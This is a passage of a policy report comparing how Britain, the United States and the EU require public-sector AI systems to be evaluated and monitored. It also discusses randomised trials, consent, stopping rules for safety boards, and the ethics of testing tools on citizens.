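| United States | Required for high-impact AI | Agencies must estimate benefits and watch for harm, without a comparison group | A reviewer inside the agency, and the budget office |
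| European Union | Required for high-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Agencies must watch for risks and report serious incidents, without a comparison group | Mostly the supplier, then national regulators |

### Britain

The Treasury published its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* in December 2024 and updated it in July 2025. Under the guidance, evaluators should first look for a way to run an experiment, and rule it out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. They should then consider quasi-experimental methods, such as difference-in-differences, which use comparison groups that are not randomly assigned.

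A small office can still run an experiment. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, 12 grant officers have 20 working days to assess applications, and each day a random half of them use the AI system. The guidance lists 60 officer-days in each group, but the correct figure is 120 (six officers a day for 20 days). The drawback of this design is that officers who switch back and forth may get confused, or behave differently from officers who always have the system.

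Theory-based methods are the third option. The evaluator writes down, step by step, how the system is supposed to achieve its results, then uses interviews, documents and data to test each step and rule out other explanations. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's main evaluation manual, recommends these methods when an agency is changing several things at once, when nobody can predict the outcomes, or when no suitable comparison group exists. These methods might show that a chatbot helped shorten telephone queues, but they usually can't show by how much.

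The last of those conditions leaves a loophole, because the manual lists a simultaneous national launch as one thing that makes comparison difficult, and governments choose how to launch their own systems. Britain's transplant authority lost its comparison group when it launched the liver score nationwide all at once. The manual urges officials to plan evaluations early, which would avoid this.

According to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the May 2026 revision of the Magenta Book included a recommendation to register evaluation plans in advance. It also added a "test and learn" approach, in which officials test an idea on a small scale and keep adjusting it. This approach does not replace a full evaluation, according to the manual.

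The manual lists only a few cases where evaluation is mandatory, such as regulations that officials must review after a set period. The Treasury has more influence through its control of spending. The *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) says that the Treasury's approval rules now require all projects and programmes to have robust evaluation plans and to log them in a public registry. However, *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* (2024) exempts most agencies and arm's-length bodies, a category that includes the transplant authority.

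Compliance is poor even for the largest projects. A 2025 review by the Evaluation Task Force, the central team that oversees evaluation, found good-quality plans for only 34% of major projects. The rest had a total cost of £456 billion. The Treasury can withhold money from departments that break their evaluation commitments. *Treasury gets departments to meet evaluation commitments without sanctions* (Markson, 2023) reported that the Treasury had not needed to do this, after giving some departments more time.

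### The United States

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the rules for American federal agencies. This memorandum from the White House budget office, known as M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must:

- test the system before using it
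- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment comes closest to measuring effects. The agency must state the benefit it expects compared with its existing process, but it can support this estimate with qualitative analysis and does not have to check it against a comparison group later. The reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency. The memorandum gives the public no rights. It also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover an American version of Robodebt.

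Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and people can opt in or out where possible.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring plans and independent review were incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

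Other agencies reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied. This may sometimes have been right, since one of the systems the Department of Energy reclassified was Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers if they can decide that a system is not high-impact.

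The definition of high-impact AI has remained in dispute. In August, the federal personnel agency said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably does not qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In September, an inspector general, an independent watchdog, told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had listed none in the spring. That same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that the tax agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. The tax agency also kept inconsistent records of its data-quality checks on high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*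 (2026).

### The European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk AI, which includes many systems for deciding benefits, assisting police and courts, or diagnosing patients. Suppliers, which the Act calls providers, must test a high-risk system and show that it meets the Act's standards before selling it. For most uses in welfare and justice, suppliers assess their own compliance. Like M-25-21, the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

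Further duties apply once a system is in use:

- Deployers, such as a benefits office, must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If it seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator. Public bodies must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using it.
- Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the standards.
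- Providers must report serious incidents to the national regulator, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. These include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Incident reports can reveal dramatic failures, but they are poorly suited to harms that show up only in averages. If a tool raises wrongful refusals of a benefit from 5% to 6%, nobody can tell which refusals it caused, so no single case looks like an incident. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing either for a harm like this would require a comparison group.

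The Act also lets providers test most kinds of high-risk AI on the public before putting it on the market. The regulator must approve the plan, and the test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the participants. These tests check whether a system meets the Act's standards. The procedure does not cover a trial like Sweden's MASAI, which compared commercial software with ordinary practice.

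The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI on the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the list includes education and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

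Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help agencies that have been unable to check how a system treats ethnic minorities or disabled people. The amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### When chance may decide

Randomised trials raise a question of equal treatment, because they may treat two people with identical claims differently. Courts have accepted some such experiments. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), an American appeals court let New York try new work rules for welfare recipients in selected districts, reasoning that a state need not choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once. Finland's parliament passed a special law before the government gave a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people in 2017. Passing a special law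 is safer when a trial changes what people are entitled to.

Randomising the information that an official sees is easier to justify. In Dane County, the court commissioner saw a printout in randomly chosen cases, but he still made every bail decision.

A trial is also easier to defend when informed people do not know which option is better. Staff may like a tool without good evidence that it works, so their enthusiasm does not rule out a trial. A trial cannot be justified if there is strong evidence that the tool does harm or if using it is illegal. For example, it would have been wrong to test Robodebt's income averaging in a randomised trial after the internal test and legal advice of 2014.

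Scarcity can also justify randomising. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in Medicaid, its public health insurance for people on low incomes. Almost 90,000 signed up, so the state held a lottery, which also gave researchers a comparison group. A lottery can still favour those in greatest need. If an agency has 100 places for 300 families, it can give the 100 neediest families a 60% chance and the other 200 a 20% chance, which fills 60 + 40 = 100 places. Researchers then compare winners and losers within each group. Software is rarely scarce, but trainers often are, which can justify introducing a tool office by office in random order.

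### Consent

HM Treasury lists informed consent among its principles for government research. But asking for consent can ruin a trial of a fraud detector. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 80% of honest claimants but only 20% of fraudulent ones agree to take part. The trial would include 7,600 honest claims and 100 fraudulent ones, so the fraud rate would appear to be 1.3% instead of 5%. The right to opt out of American pilot programmes could cause the same problem.

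Evaluators can sometimes hardly ask for consent, as in the Colorado trial, because many families there never learn that anyone has reported them to child protection. American federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The rules also exempt many federal studies of public benefit programmes if the agency lists them publicly before they start. A waiver makes outside review more important, and *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee while designing a trial.

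The EU AI Act lets people refuse to take part in a supplier's six-month test of a benefits system, but it gives them no right to refuse the same system once it is in routine use.

### Safety boards and stopping rules

Medical trials often have an independent safety board, a small panel of outsiders who see each group's results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. M-25-21 does not require one. Such a board needs a stopping rule, set in advance, because every look at the data is another chance to mistake random variation for an effect. If a tool has no effect and the board applies the usual 5% significance test at each of five equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

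The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, demands very strong evidence early and relaxes later. For five checks, the difference between the groups at check *k*, divided by its standard error, has to exceed

$$2.04 \times \sqrt{5/k}$$

Suppose a trial adds 2,000 people to each group between checks, and serious harms affect 3.2% of people with the tool and 2.0% of those without it:

| Check | People per group | Threshold for stopping | Result, if the gap persists |
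|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.56 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3.23 | 3.37 |

The trial would stop at the second check, by which time the tool would have harmed another 24 people (1.2% of 2,000). A board can require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. With a threshold of 1.96 for harm at every check, it would have stopped this trial at the first check. That threshold also gives about a 7% chance of stopping a trial of a harmless tool. The risk is often acceptable, because an agency can test a rejected tool again later but may be unable to undo an injury. Trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate how well a tool works, because chance often helps a result to cross the threshold.

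Stopping rules protect participants only if outcomes appear quickly enough. In MASAI, some of the missed cancers were discovered only after enrolment had ended. The board of such a trial has to rely on earlier signs, such as the number of cancers found at screening.

### Citizens as test subjects

Critics may object that a randomised trial turns citizens into test subjects. The objection is strongest when people cannot refuse the service, as in detention or last-resort benefits, and when the harm may be permanent. People on low incomes also depend more on public services, so they would bear a disproportionate share of the testing.

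The usual reply is that introducing a system without evaluating it is itself an uncontrolled experiment. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses an extra 1% of applicants. A trial that uses it on 10,000 people would harm about 100 of them and probably reveal the fault. A national launch covering a million applicants a year would harm 10,000 of them, perhaps without anyone noticing.

This reply is strongest when the government would otherwise introduce the system for everyone. It is much weaker when the government might not introduce the system at all, because then the trial itself exposes people to the risk. It also doesn't answer Amnesty International's objection to risk profiling as such. An agency can reduce the harm by reopening the cases that a trial shows it got wrong, but this only helps when the decision can be reversed, as with a refused grant, and not when someone has already spent a night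 in jail.
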